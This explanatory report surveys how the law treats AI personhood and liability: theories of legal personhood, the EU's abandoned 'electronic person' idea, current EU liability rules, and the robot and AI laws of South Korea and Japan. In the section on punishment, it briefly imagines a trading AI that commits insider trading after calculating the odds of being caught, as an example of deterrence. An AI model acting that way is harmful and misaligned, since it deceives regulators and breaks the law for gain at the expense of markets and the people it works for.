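# How Different Jurisdictions Treat the Legal and Moral Status of AI

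## Legal status, moral status and the ways law can treat an AI system

The legal status of an artificial intelligence (AI) system determines what it can do in law and what others may do to it. The main distinction is between persons and things. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name, so it can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A thing is something that persons own and use. The law currently treats AI systems as things wherever it has addressed the question, according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025). If software damages property or agrees to a bad contract, lawyers look for the human or company behind it.

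Governments disagree about whether an AI system could ever become a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most advanced robots the status of "electronic person". Idaho ruled out personhood for AI in 2022, and three other US states have since passed laws on the subject. In May 2026 Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill for companies run by AI systems.

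Moral status is separate from legal status. A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. A parliament can vote to make a company a legal person, but the vote can't give the company moral status.

### Persons without a body or a mind

Lawyers recognise two kinds of legal person. A natural person is a human being, who is a legal person simply by being human. A juridical person is a non-human legal person that the law creates, such as a company or a city. Both have legal personhood, known as "legal personality" in EU and British texts.

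The company is the most familiar example of a legal person that is not a human being. In 1819 the US Supreme Court described a corporation as an "artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) sets this description among several rival accounts of what companies are. Some scholars treat the company as a label for a set of private agreements, others as a creation of the state, and a few think it develops interests of its own. Courts have never needed to choose between these theories, because whichever is right, the company owns its assets and owes its debts, and under limited liability its shareholders lose only what they put in.

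Ships have a more unusual legal status. In 1902 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a Russian conscript named Alexandroff had deserted from a ship. A treaty provided for the arrest of deserters from Russian vessels, but the cruiser he had come to man was still under construction in Philadelphia. Justice Brown, writing for the Court in *Tucker v. Alexandroff*, held that the cruiser became a ship when she was launched. Before launch, a vessel is "a mere congeries of wood and iron". Once in the water she "acquires a personality of her own" and can contract, commit a tort (a civil wrong) and owe damages for it. A ship's creditors could sue her in her own name, but she could sue them only in her owner's, whereas a company can sue and be sued in its own name.

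New Zealand went further still in section 14 of its *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*, which gives the Whanganui River "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person". According to *Fluid Personality* (Collins and Esterling, 2019), this was the first legislation anywhere to declare a river a legal person, and the river can now sue those who harm it. It does so through Te Pou Tupua, an office of two people that the Act describes as the river's "human face". The Māori tribes with interests in the river nominate one person and a government minister nominates the other. The two exercise the river's rights and answer for its liabilities, but they don't risk their own money as long as they act within their role and in good faith.

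Alexander and colleagues think people read too much into such cases. They argue that a suit against a ship is a way to reach owners who are absent or unknown, and that the legal person in a river case is really an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river. The New Zealand Act is hard to square with the claim about rivers, since it defines its legal person as the river itself, "from the mountains to the sea". Alexander and colleagues are right, though, that humans sign for the company, the ship and the river. The precedents show that a legal person needs neither a human body nor a mind, but they don't show how the law would cope with a juridical person that could sign for itself, a possibility that AI introduces.

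### Two theories of legal personhood

The older theory holds that a person is whatever has legal rights or duties. The American jurist John Chipman Gray gave the classic statement of it in 1909, and Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, calls it the predominant legal concept of personhood. The Helsinki legal philosopher Visa Kurki named it the Orthodox View. It makes personhood what the philosopher Richard Tur called an "empty slot". Under this theory, even an elephant or a computer would be a person if it had a single legal right or duty.

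Whether something counts as a legal person can depend on whether the definition requires both rights and duties or only one of them. In 2014 a New York appeals court refused to treat a chimpanzee as a person, reasoning that persons must bear duties as well as hold rights. Kurki points out in *Legal Personhood* (2023) that this test, taken literally, also excludes babies.

The "or" version of the Orthodox View misclassifies some beings under both the will theory and the interest theory of rights. On the will theory, a right is an enforceable choice over another's duty, such as a creditor's choice to demand payment or forgive the debt. Babies can't make such choices, so they would have no rights and would not be persons. On the interest theory, a right exists wherever someone's duty serves the holder's interests. Cruelty laws would then give dogs rights and make them persons, but American judges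 have repeatedly denied that animals are persons.

Kurki's alternative, the bundle theory, treats personhood as a cluster of separable capacities, which he calls incidents. No single incident is necessary or sufficient for personhood. The passive incidents require no action from their holder. These are protection of life and bodily integrity, the capacity to own property, standing in court (through a representative if need be), and immunity from being anyone's property. Active incidents include making one's own contracts and being responsible for one's own crimes. A baby has the passive incidents, and an adult normally has both kinds. Slaves in the American South were property, but courts could convict them of crimes. They therefore bore a burden of legal personhood without most of its benefits, a status the Orthodox View has no good way to describe.

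Kurki also imagines a woman who can own property and sign contracts, but whom anyone may hit or kill without consequence. She has the capacity for rights in private law, but calling her a legal person would still be odd.

Kurki concedes that the bundle theory blurs the line between persons and non-persons. A judge deciding whether the word "person" in a statute covers a new entity needs a yes-or-no answer. Raffael Fasel, one of Kurki's critics, has suggested keeping the simple definition but counting only fundamental rights, which would avoid classifying dogs as persons while keeping the line fairly clear.

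Scholars also disagree about what can be a legal person. David Gunkel and Jordan Wales, whom Kurki quotes, hold that an AI system can be a legal person as soon as some legal authority decides that it is. Kurki replies that a legislature could not make one particular sip of coffee a legal person, because nobody could say what the law meant. He thinks a legal person must at least have interests, and must also be capable of rational action to hold the active capacities. This would limit legal personhood mainly to sentient beings (those capable of experiences that feel good or bad) and organised human groups, though AI systems might also qualify.

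### What the law could grant an AI system, one capacity at a time

The bundle theory is more useful for AI because a legislature can grant one capacity and withhold another. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (Kurki, 2019) works through the options.

Ownership comes first because several other capacities depend on it. Banks already use software that trades shares, but the money and the trades belong to the bank. To let the software own things, the law would have to set aside assets in its name and decide how far to separate them from its operator's. Roman law had a partial form of this for slaves, the *peculium*. A master gave a slave a fund to trade with, was liable for the slave's debts only up to the fund's value, and could take it back at will. Kurki argues that an AI system in charge of a subsidiary has no more than a *peculium* as long as the parent company can end the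 arrangement, and that it would be an extension of its owner's personhood.

When an AI system makes a contract, the law could treat it as a tool, a representative or a person. Suppose the system agrees to terms its operator would never have accepted. If the law treats it as a tool, like a word processor, the operator is most likely bound and can at best sue the programmer. If the law treats it as a representative, the contract may fail because the system exceeded its authority, and the other party then carries some of the risk. The system becomes a party itself only if it is a person. Kurki thinks it wouldn't need to understand contracts in any felt way, as long as business partners could rely on it to adjust its behaviour after signing. Commerce may not need AI systems to be persons, though. Chesterman notes that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law in the United States,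 already validates deals that software concludes, without making the software a person.

The law can treat the capacity to sue separately from the capacity to be sued, as the ship example showed. A right to sue would let an AI system, or a human acting for it, enforce what others owe it. Being able to sue an AI system helps a victim only if the system can pay. Chesterman gives the example of a self-driving car that is its own legal person. The manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages, which is "an empty formality" if the car owns nothing.

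Kurki argues at some length that the law could punish an AI system, though this sounds like the least plausible item on the list. He imagines a trading system that calculates the odds of getting caught and engages in insider trading because it expects to profit. A fine would change that calculation if the system had assets. The threat of being switched off would also change it, even if the system didn't fear this, because a disabled system can't pursue its goals. Kurki doesn't think punishing the programmers instead is always the answer, because they often can't predict what a learning system will do. The law can still hold them responsible if they deliberately build a system to commit crimes. His argument works as an account of deterrence, but for readers who think punishment should also express blame, it leaves open whether an AI system is someone who can be blamed.

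The last capacity is protection from harm. Kurki imagines a "Robot Welfare Act" that forbids gratuitous cruelty to household robots because people have come to believe that the robots feel pain. If the robots matter for their own sake, then on the interest theory they now have rights, and on the Orthodox View that makes them persons. Kurki says they are no more persons than animals are, but would probably become persons if nobody could own them any longer and trying to shut one down counted as attempted homicide. This disagreement could have practical effects in a state that had both a robot cruelty law and a ban on AI personhood, because the two laws would contradict each other on the Orthodox View but not on Kurki's.

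### Useful persons and beings that matter

A company has legal status without moral status. It can win damages, but hardly anyone thinks that dissolving a solvent company wrongs the company, as distinct from its staff or shareholders. (Some philosophers have argued that corporations are moral persons too; legislators and judges have shown little interest.)

Animals may be the reverse case. Many animal protection laws now treat animals as deserving protection for their own sake, Liebman writes, and some states have recognized animal sentience in statute. But American courts have not recognized animals as legal persons, and in 2022 New York's highest court refused to treat an elephant named Happy as one.

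There are two grounds for making something a legal person, which Chesterman calls instrumental and inherent. On the instrumental ground, personhood is a practical device, justified only if it does some good, as it does when it lets thousands of investors trade under one name. On the inherent ground, the law owes personhood to a being because of what that being is. A legislature can withdraw personhood granted as a device once it stops being useful, but it wrongs someone if it withdraws personhood it owed them. The two grounds also support different parts of the bundle of rights and duties. Convenience is a reason to let an entity own property, make contracts and be sued, while moral status is first of all a reason to protect it.

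The instrumental case for AI personhood rests on accountability. When a system causes harm that nobody intended or foresaw, there may be no human at fault, and personhood would let the victim hold the system itself liable. Chesterman thinks personhood would more likely reduce accountability, because developers could build autonomy into a product and then disclaim control. He prefers strict duties of oversight and compulsory financial security, which leave the victim a solvent human or company to sue. That seems right for AI systems without substantial assets, but the argument weakens as the assets grow.

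The inherent case depends on facts that nobody has established. Its supporters say that once an AI system reasons and converses as humans do, denying it a matching status would be unjust. Chesterman objects that sociable behaviour is poor evidence of moral agency, since users of Eliza, a simple 1960s chatbot, often believed it understood them even after hearing how it worked. He thinks most legal systems could grant AI legal personality, but none has to, and all should refrain for now.

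### Four postures

Some jurisdictions refuse to grant AI legal personhood. Idaho's statute provides that AI "shall not be granted personhood", and Utah's, from 2024, also forbids government bodies to recognise it. Others have considered granting AI some of the rights and duties of a legal person. The European Parliament's proposed "electronic person" status was chiefly a way to make robots liable for damage, and Argentina's bill would use company law. Others have made symbolic grants. Saudi Arabia announced citizenship for Sophia, a humanoid robot, in 2017, and Tokyo gave online "residency" to a chatbot in the character of a seven-year-old boy. Chesterman calls such gestures publicity stunts.

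The fourth way is to leave the question open. *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, aims to raise awareness and help identify areas for reform. The Legal Futures article *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality* reports the Commission's view that it is "not clear presently" that any AI system is advanced enough to warrant legal personality, and that lawmakers will increasingly consider granting it if AI progresses fast enough.

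The differences can matter across borders because states commonly recognize companies formed under one another's laws. An AI system that gains the power to own property and make contracts in one country may therefore do business in another that would not have granted it that power.

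## The European Union: from the electronic person to liability without one

The European Parliament came to the idea of electronic persons by asking who pays when a robot causes harm. Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member from Luxembourg assigned to draft Parliament's position on robots, submitted a first version to its Legal Affairs Committee in May 2016. In *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, Delvaux (2016) argued that the more autonomous robots become, the less the law can treat them as tools of a manufacturer, owner or user. She considered the ordinary liability rules insufficient for such robots and wanted new ones that could hold a robot partly or entirely responsible for what it did. She also asked whether the law should class robots as natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects, or create a new category for them.

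ITPro's *Should working robots be considered "electronic persons"?* quotes the clause that made the draft famous, which would have given the most sophisticated robots "specific rights and obligations", including an obligation to make good any damage they caused. Fortune's *Robots Could Soon Be Classified as ‘Electronic Persons’ in Europe* (2016) opened with the new status and the prospect of owners paying social security for their robots. Patrick Schwarzkopf of the German engineering association VDMA was among those who objected.

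The committee then toned the text down. *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017), presented in January 2017, no longer called the ordinary rules insufficient and only raised the question of whether they were. It also dropped the list running from natural persons to objects, as well as a remark that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics apply to designers and operators "until such time, if ever" as robots become self-aware. That remark had hinted at a reason for giving robots a status that was unrelated to compensation.

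### What Parliament asked for

The European Parliament adopted its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) on 16 February 2017. Electronic persons appear in only one sub-paragraph, 59(f), at the end of a list of options. Parliament asked the European Commission, which alone can propose most EU laws, to "explore, analyse and consider the implications of all possible legal solutions". The list starts with compulsory insurance for certain kinds of robot, modelled on car insurance, and a compensation fund. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a fund could have their liability limited. A public register would give each robot a number, so that anyone dealing with it could look up its fund and who had contributed.

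Parliament listed "creating a specific legal status for robots in the long run" only after the other options. Under this status, the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The wording omits the "rights" that appeared in the 2016 draft. Parliament also stated, in paragraph 56, that "at least at the present stage" responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. Its recommendations on civil liability for the future directive, set out in an annex, include insurance and a fund but not electronic persons.

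The earlier options on the list would already have given a robot much of what a company has: a separate fund, limited liability for the people who paid into it, and an entry in a public register. Electronic personhood would have let the robot itself owe the debts that the fund was meant to pay. This makes 59(f) less radical than its reputation suggests, though it also raises the question of what personhood would have added.

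The European Parliament passed the resolution by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, according to the Polish edition of its official minutes, *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017). Parliament's Estonian press release from the same day, *Saadikud soovivad uusi robootikat käsitlevaid õigusnorme* (2017), and EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) also give 396. Parliament's online summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, incorrectly gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. The minutes list 451 to 138 as the result of a separate vote on whether to keep the word "strictly" in a passage about manufacturers and owners being strictly liable. A request of this kind needs a majority of all members, which was then 376 of 751, so the resolution passed with 20 votes to spare.

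More than 38 members, and separately the Eurosceptic EFDD group, moved to delete 59(f), the clause on the electronic person, but the European Parliament rejected the deletion by 313 votes to 285. On the same day, members voted down a call for a debate on basic income and a recital that suggested taxing robots' work. In the European Parliament press release, Delvaux accused a right-wing coalition of refusing to consider the possible harm to the labour market.

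The Commission didn't have to follow the resolution, but it had to give reasons if it refused, as EU Reporter noted. The Commission never proposed an electronic person.

### The responsibility gap

The problem behind 59(f) is known as the responsibility gap, a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. Suppose a robot keeps learning after its owner buys it and does something harmful that nobody predicted. Under ordinary fault rules, the victim has to find someone who could have foreseen and avoided the harm. If the robot was working properly when it left the factory and the owner followed the manual, nobody was at fault and the victim bears the loss.

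Product liability doesn't depend on fault, but the victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The European Parliament thought the EU's 1985 directive on defective products wouldn't adequately protect people harmed by the new generation of robots, because those robots would learn from experience in ways nobody could foresee. Parliament described the directive too narrowly, as covering only manufacturing defects, when it also covered unsafe designs and missing warnings. Still, a victim would have had trouble proving that a system was defective from the start if it had changed itself since the sale.

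The resolution itself gives a good reason to doubt that closing this gap requires a new kind of person. Parliament acknowledged that the law could hold manufacturers, operators, owners or users strictly liable, which means liable without fault. It explained that the victim would then have to prove only the damage and a causal link to the robot's harmful functioning, whether or not anyone foresaw the behaviour. A legislature can therefore close the gap by requiring a human or a company to pay. Making the robot liable would close it only if someone gave the robot money to pay victims.

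Strict liability leaves a moral gap, because a company can pay for an accident without anyone deserving blame for it, and some people will feel that something is missing. Holding an insured robot liable instead would leave the same gap.

### Objections, and the company as a model

In October 2016, before the vote, the European Parliament published a study for its Legal Affairs Committee that urged lawmakers to "resist calls to establish a legal personality based on science fiction". The study also warned, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, that personhood for a "non-living, non-conscious entity" would be an error and would call Europe's humanist foundations into question. That argument is about symbolism, and it would also count against legal personality for companies.

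Nathalie Nevejans, the French legal scholar who wrote the study, was also a leading signatory of an open letter that more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics sent to the Commission in April 2018. They thought Parliament had overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do and was wrong to assume that nobody could prove liability for the damage. They also rejected each legal model on which a robot's status could rest. A robot with the status of a natural person would acquire human rights such as dignity and a claim to pay. The company model requires humans to represent and direct the robot, and the trust model, in which one person manages property for another's benefit, requires a human trustee.

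In May 2017, the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, trade unions and other civil society groups, opposed any legal status for robots or AI. Its main worry was moral hazard. The threat of paying damages makes manufacturers careful, and they would have less reason to be if liability moved to the robot. The committee also considered the comparison with companies misplaced, because a natural person is always ultimately responsible for a company.

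Defenders of the proposal replied that nobody had suggested treating robots as humans. Delvaux said in early 2017 that she had in mind something like the legal personality of companies, and that it would not come soon. This is a fair answer to the letter's point about human rights, since the adopted text gives robots a duty to pay but no rights.

The comparison with companies is a weaker answer to the committee's other objections. The committee overstated its case in one respect, because it did not address limited liability, which protects a company's investors. But humans make a company's decisions, and they can lose their jobs or be sued if they make them badly. An electronic person would also have protected investors, but humans would not necessarily have made its decisions. Defenders most needed to answer the moral hazard objection, and compulsory insurance answers it only in part. Premiums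 that rise with the number of accidents would give a manufacturer some reason to build safer robots, provided the manufacturer pays them.

The Commission referred the question to a group of liability experts, who concluded in November 2019 that autonomous systems do not need legal personality for the purposes of liability. They reasoned that the harm caused by even a fully autonomous system generally results from risks that existing legal persons have created or control, and that where it doesn't, it is better to give those persons new duties than to create a new kind of person. An electronic person would also need assets to pay damages, and victims could recover no more than those assets unless someone else covered the rest. If it were to earn the assets itself, legislators would face the much larger task of deciding how it could own property and make contracts.

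The experts preferred strict liability for whoever operates a risky system in public spaces, with compulsory insurance in some cases. Their conclusion covers only liability and doesn't rule out legal personality for other purposes, such as company law.

### The reversal of October 2020

The European Parliament changed its position in its resolution of 20 October 2020, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*. Paragraph 7 states that "it is not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". Parliament's reason was that harm from AI is nearly always the result of "someone building, deploying or interfering with the systems".

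In the same paragraph, Parliament conceded that the opacity and autonomy of AI systems could make it very difficult, or even impossible, to trace a particular harmful act to a particular human input or design decision. Its solution in 2020 was to make the people who create, maintain or control the risk liable anyway, whereas the 2017 resolution had treated untraceable harm as a possible reason to create a new legal person.

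The European Parliament proposed placing liability mainly on the operator, whom it compared to the owner of a car. It distinguished frontend operators, who have some control over the risk of running the system and benefit from its use, from backend operators, who continuously define the technology's features and supply data and support. If there were several operators, a victim could claim the full amount from any of them, and they would then divide the cost according to how much control each had. Operators of high-risk autonomous systems would be strictly liable.

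Two other resolutions that month also rejected legal personality for AI, according to *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, an article that first appeared on the European Law Blog and argues that Parliament got it wrong. One of them, on intellectual property, gave as a reason that personality for AI could reduce the incentives of human creators. (The European Patent Office had by then ruled that only a natural person can be an inventor.)

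The article argues from the position of an ordinary user, whom an AI product may reach through a chain of developers and deployers in several countries, tied together by licences the user has never seen. Finding the right defendant would take expensive lawyers and technical experts. If the AI system were a legal person, the user would know whom to sue. The article therefore proposes a "digital person" alongside the natural person and the company, which humans would run as they now run corporations. Each field of law, from tax to competition, could then have its own rules for digital persons, as it does for companies.

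The article also criticises the statement, in an annex to the civil liability resolution, that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience". If Parliament meant that legal personality depends on having a human conscience, the article is right that this was a mistake, because companies have legal personality without one.

The article is less convincing on liability. Parliament had already dealt with the hidden chain of suppliers by pointing the victim to the operator, who would often be the first visible contact. An operator is as easy to name as a digital person and more likely to have money. The article concedes that personality could be used to deflect liability, perhaps for self-driving cars or military operations, and that it should perhaps not be available in those cases. But accidents involving autonomous vehicles were a large part of the reason for the 2017 proposal.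 The argument that personality would let each field of law develop its own rules holds up better against this objection, though it would need an example of a problem that existing companies can't solve.

### What took the electronic person's place

EU law now divides responsibility for AI among people and organisations. It uses separate instruments to prevent harm and to compensate for it, and one planned part is missing.

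The AI Act of 2024 aims to prevent harm. It places most of its duties on the provider, who develops an AI system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, and on the deployer, who uses the system professionally. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document how it works, and design it so that humans can oversee it. The deployer has to follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs. A deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system can become subject to the provider's duties. Many of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them. Authorities can fine those who break the rules, but the Act does not give an injured person a claim for damages.

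The AI Liability Directive was supposed to help with such claims. The Commission's proposal, published in September 2022, was more modest than what Parliament had requested two years earlier, because it left out strict liability for operators. A victim would still have had to show that somebody was at fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some circumstances would have presumed that the fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between governments and Parliament, and it did so later that year.

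That leaves the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) as the main EU law on compensation for harm from AI. It treats software as a product, whether or not it is built into a machine, and AI developers as manufacturers. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after the sale. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects caused by later updates under their control.

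The victim must still prove defect, damage and causation, but the directive makes this easier. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if it doesn't, they presume the product was defective. They also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, it can be enough to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage.

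Some of the responsibility gap remains. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. This defence could be very useful to makers of unpredictable learning systems. Member states may withhold it under certain conditions, so the outcome can depend on the country.

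Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 to replace its 1989 Product Liability Act. In a state that misses the deadline, victims can't simply rely on the directive against a private company. Judges there must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a victim who loses out may have a claim against the state.

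### Who pays for a delivery robot's accident

Suppose a supermarket runs a small delivery robot that travels on the pavement at walking pace. One company built it and another supplied the navigation software, which keeps learning from the robot's trips. The robot swerves around a parked bicycle and knocks down a pedestrian, who breaks a wrist and can't work for two months.

Under the 2017 idea, the pedestrian would have noted the robot's number and looked it up in the register. If the Commission had chosen compulsory insurance and strict liability, the pedestrian would have needed to prove only that the robot caused the injury. The insurer would have paid, or the compensation fund if there was no insurance. If the robot had also been an electronic person, the pedestrian could have sued the robot itself, but the money would have come from the same insurance policy or fund. Personhood would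 have mattered if that money ran out. Parliament did not want damages for personal injury restricted merely because a robot had caused it, but it also wanted limited liability for those who contributed to the fund, and it did not explain who would pay the rest.

Today the pedestrian can't sue the robot. If the robot reached the market after 9 December 2026 and the country has put the new directive into law, the pedestrian can claim against the manufacturer, and also against the software company if its navigation system was defective. Each can be liable for the whole amount. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the pedestrian can claim against the importer. A court can order the companies to disclose the relevant logs and test results, which helps a pedestrian who saw only the robot turn sharply. If the robot reached the market earlier, the 1985 rules apply and the claim is harder to prove.

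The claim against the supermarket depends on national law. In France, the keeper of a thing is liable for the damage it does, regardless of fault. In a country that requires negligence, the pedestrian would have to show, for instance, that the supermarket had ignored a manufacturer's warning or failed to supervise the robot adequately. A breach of the AI Act's duties could be useful evidence if the Act classes the robot's system as high-risk.

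In a country with only fault-based liability for operators, the pedestrian may get nothing from the manufacturer or the supermarket if the robot was not defective and the supermarket did everything right. EU rules on compulsory motor insurance leave out vehicles this slow, though a national law may cover them. Two schemes that the EU did not adopt could have compensated the pedestrian without making the robot a person. One would have combined the 2017 options of insurance and a fund with strict liability. The other was the strict operator liability that Parliament wanted in 2020, which could have covered this accident if the robot had counted as high-risk.

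The EU has not prohibited AI personhood either. Parliament's resolutions are not binding, and the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive do not say who may be a legal person. A member state could in principle create an electronic person under its own law, and other member states would then have to deal with it because of the free movement of companies. Under the AI Act, a provider or deployer can be any "natural or legal person" or another body. Read literally, that could include an AI system with legal personality under a member state's law.

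## South Korea, Japan and China: ethics charters, framework laws and court rulings

The organisers of a Japanese robot fair issued a declaration on living with robots in 2004. South Korea's government announced a charter on robot ethics in 2007, ten years before the European Parliament voted on electronic persons, and Chinese ministries published several sets of rules on human-like AI and robots in 2026. None of these texts makes an AI system a legal person. The civil codes of all three countries give private rights and duties to human beings and to the organisations that statutes provide for, so a robot could hold rights only if a legislature changed the law. One member of South Korea's parliament tried to start such a change in 2017.

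### South Korea's charter

South Korea's Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy promised in March 2007 to finish its Robot Ethics Charter that year. According to TechCentral.ie's *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter* (2007), the ministry wanted it to cover the development of robots, the ethics of their users, and standards for rebuilding and destroying them. Reuters reported that a task force of twelve scientists, doctors and psychologists was writing it, while the BBC (2007) described a team of five that included futurists and a science fiction writer. Both reported that the charter would protect people and robots from each other.

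The resulting draft has seven articles. Its stated aim is a human-centred ethics for the coexistence of people and robots. A robot should obey people as a friend, helper and companion, and must not injure them. Manufacturers must respect human dignity and protect personal information. Users should respect the robot as a friend of humans, and must not abuse it or modify it illegally.

The ban on abuse comes closest to a right for robots, but it is a rule for users. It could be meant to protect the owner's property or to discourage cruelty in general. Jong-Hwan Kim, a leading Korean roboticist, wanted robots protected for their own sake. He expected them to have motivation and emotion, and The Independent quoted him as arguing that people would have to treat them "in the same way that we take care of pets". The ministry also had a commercial motive. Sim Hag-Bong, who directed its robot division,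 said the charter reflected a "determination to secure the upper hand in the field of service robots", according to Dawn's *S Korea on way to becoming full fledged robot producer*.

The charter gained a statutory basis in 2008 through the *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act*. Article 2 defines the charter as "a code of conduct established for persons" who develop, make or use intelligent robots. This definition gives robots no rights or duties. The charter's purpose is to prevent harm such as the "destruction of social order" and to make sure that robots improve human lives.

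Under Article 18 the government "may enact and promulgate" the charter but is not required to. The Act also requires a national robot plan every five years, and each plan must cover how the charter will be put into practice, even though the government may never adopt one. There is no sign that any government has promulgated it. Article 18 remains in the Act's contents list published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI). A 2024 decree, also in the KLRI (2024) database, has articles on a robot ethics advisory committee and on the charter's content. The government could still adopt a charter, nearly two decades after the first draft.

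Readers searching for the charter online may instead find a "South Korean Robot Ethics Charter 2012", which lists a right under Korean law for robots to exist without fear of injury or death. The 2008 Act contains no such right.

Most of the 2008 Act promotes the robotics industry. It provides for subsidies, statistics and "robotlands", areas with exhibition halls and other facilities for robots. The legal persons it provides for are organisations, such as the intelligent robot investment company, which must invest at least half its capital in robotics and distributes its earnings to shareholders.

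Later amendments deal with delivery robots. Since late 2023, certified robots have been allowed on South Korean pavements, and the Road Traffic Act counts them as pedestrians. The operator must control the robot properly and carry insurance, so an injured pedestrian in Seoul may have an insurer to claim from, although the robot is not a person. *South Korea*, the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the country's AI rules, describes the amended robot Act as setting operating conditions for outdoor robots. *Robots Want to Work More*, a column in the newspaper Asia Business Daily, treated the changes as a step towards making robots members of society with social obligations, but the law places those obligations on the operator.

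### The 2017 bill and the AI Basic Act

In July 2017, within months of the European Parliament's resolution on robots, Park Young-sun, a member of South Korea's governing Democratic Party, took up its idea in a bill for a Robot Basic Act. The bill would have required the government to prepare policies on giving robots the status of electronic persons "with specific rights and duties", and on compensating people whom robots harmed. This wording is closer to Delvaux's 2016 draft than to the resolution the Parliament adopted, which left out the rights.

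Passing the bill would not have made any robot a person straight away. The government would first have had to work out what an electronic person could own, who would act for it and where its money would come from. The bill lapsed when the Korean parliament's term ended in May 2020.

South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, doesn't return to the idea. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has translated it as the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*. It became law in January 2025 as Act No. 20676 (KLRI, 2025) and took effect a year later.

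South Korea's AI Basic Act is binding and applies to "AI business operators", meaning the companies, organisations, public bodies and individuals that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. They must tell users in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI. High-impact AI includes systems that assess school students and other systems that significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. Operators of these systems must manage the risks and ensure human oversight. Fines can reach 30 million won (roughly $20,000), though the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing any.

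The Act also allows, but does not require, the government to issue ethical principles for AI. Park, Cho and Lim write in *A Tough Balancing Act* that Korean policy has often put promoting AI ahead of preventing harm, at least at first. The robot charter's history fits that description, since the law meant to give it force was mainly a programme of industrial support.

### Japan's declaration and its AI law

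The Fukuoka World Robot Declaration, issued at an international robot fair in Japan on 25 February 2004, is not binding. It states three expectations for next-generation robots: they will coexist with human beings as partners, assist people physically and psychologically, and contribute to a safe and peaceful society. It attaches no rights or duties to the word "partner". The rest of the declaration is about creating a market for robots through special zones to test them, standards to help the public accept them, and purchases by public bodies.

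Japan's parliament passed its first general AI law, the AI Promotion Act, in May 2025. It creates an AI Strategy Headquarters under the prime minister and requires the government to adopt a basic plan. Companies that develop or use AI have to cooperate with government policy, but the Act sets no penalties for refusing. If AI infringes people's rights, the government can investigate and give the companies guidance.

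Japan's AI Promotion Act is binding law, but very little of it can be enforced against a company. It treats AI as technology that substitutes for human abilities such as reasoning and judgment. Under Japan's Civil Code, a juridical person can exist only if the Code or another statute provides for it, and the AI Promotion Act does not provide for AI to be one. Some Japanese cities have entered robots on ceremonial registers, but this has no effect in private law. Patent rulings in Japan and South Korea have required the inventor to be human.

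### The cultural explanation

Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, holds that spirits can dwell in trees, rocks and other things. Many writers use this to explain Japan's interest in robots. They argue that people raised in an animist culture distinguish less sharply between living beings and objects, and so feel more at ease with machines that act like people. One could easily go on to claim that East Asian law must be friendlier to robots too.

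The legal texts don't support that inference. The binding statutes in South Korea and Japan put duties on people and organisations. The Korean draft that calls robots friends and the Fukuoka declaration that calls them partners are not law, though their language is warmer than the European Parliament's. The Korean bill of 2017 did propose a status for robots, but it took its central concept from Europe. Shinto is a Japanese religion, so it can't explain much about South Korea or China.

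The evidence that Japanese people are especially positive about robots is also weaker than commonly assumed. In 2007 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published a survey of negative attitudes towards robots among 467 people from seven countries. The Japanese participants were less positive than the stereotype suggests, and the Americans were the most positive. In 2009 Karl MacDorman, Sandosh Vasudevan and Chin-Chang Ho compared staff at a Japanese university and an American one. The Japanese staff had far more experience of robots, but in tests of automatic associations both groups linked pleasant things more strongly with humans than with robots, and weapons more strongly with robots.

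These studies can't show what the Japanese public thinks today. They are old, about half of Bartneck's participants came from online communities for Sony's robot dog Aibo, and university staff don't represent the general public. Still, the studies are a good reason not to assume that Japanese people have a special affection for robots.

Selma Šabanović, a scholar of Japanese robotics, argued in 2014 that Japanese researchers and officials helped construct the idea of a national robot culture, partly by presenting new machines as continuations of selected traditions. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson has contrasted the symbolic honours that Japanese authorities give robots with the legal position of many foreign residents. If she is right, these honours may have more to do with politics than religion.

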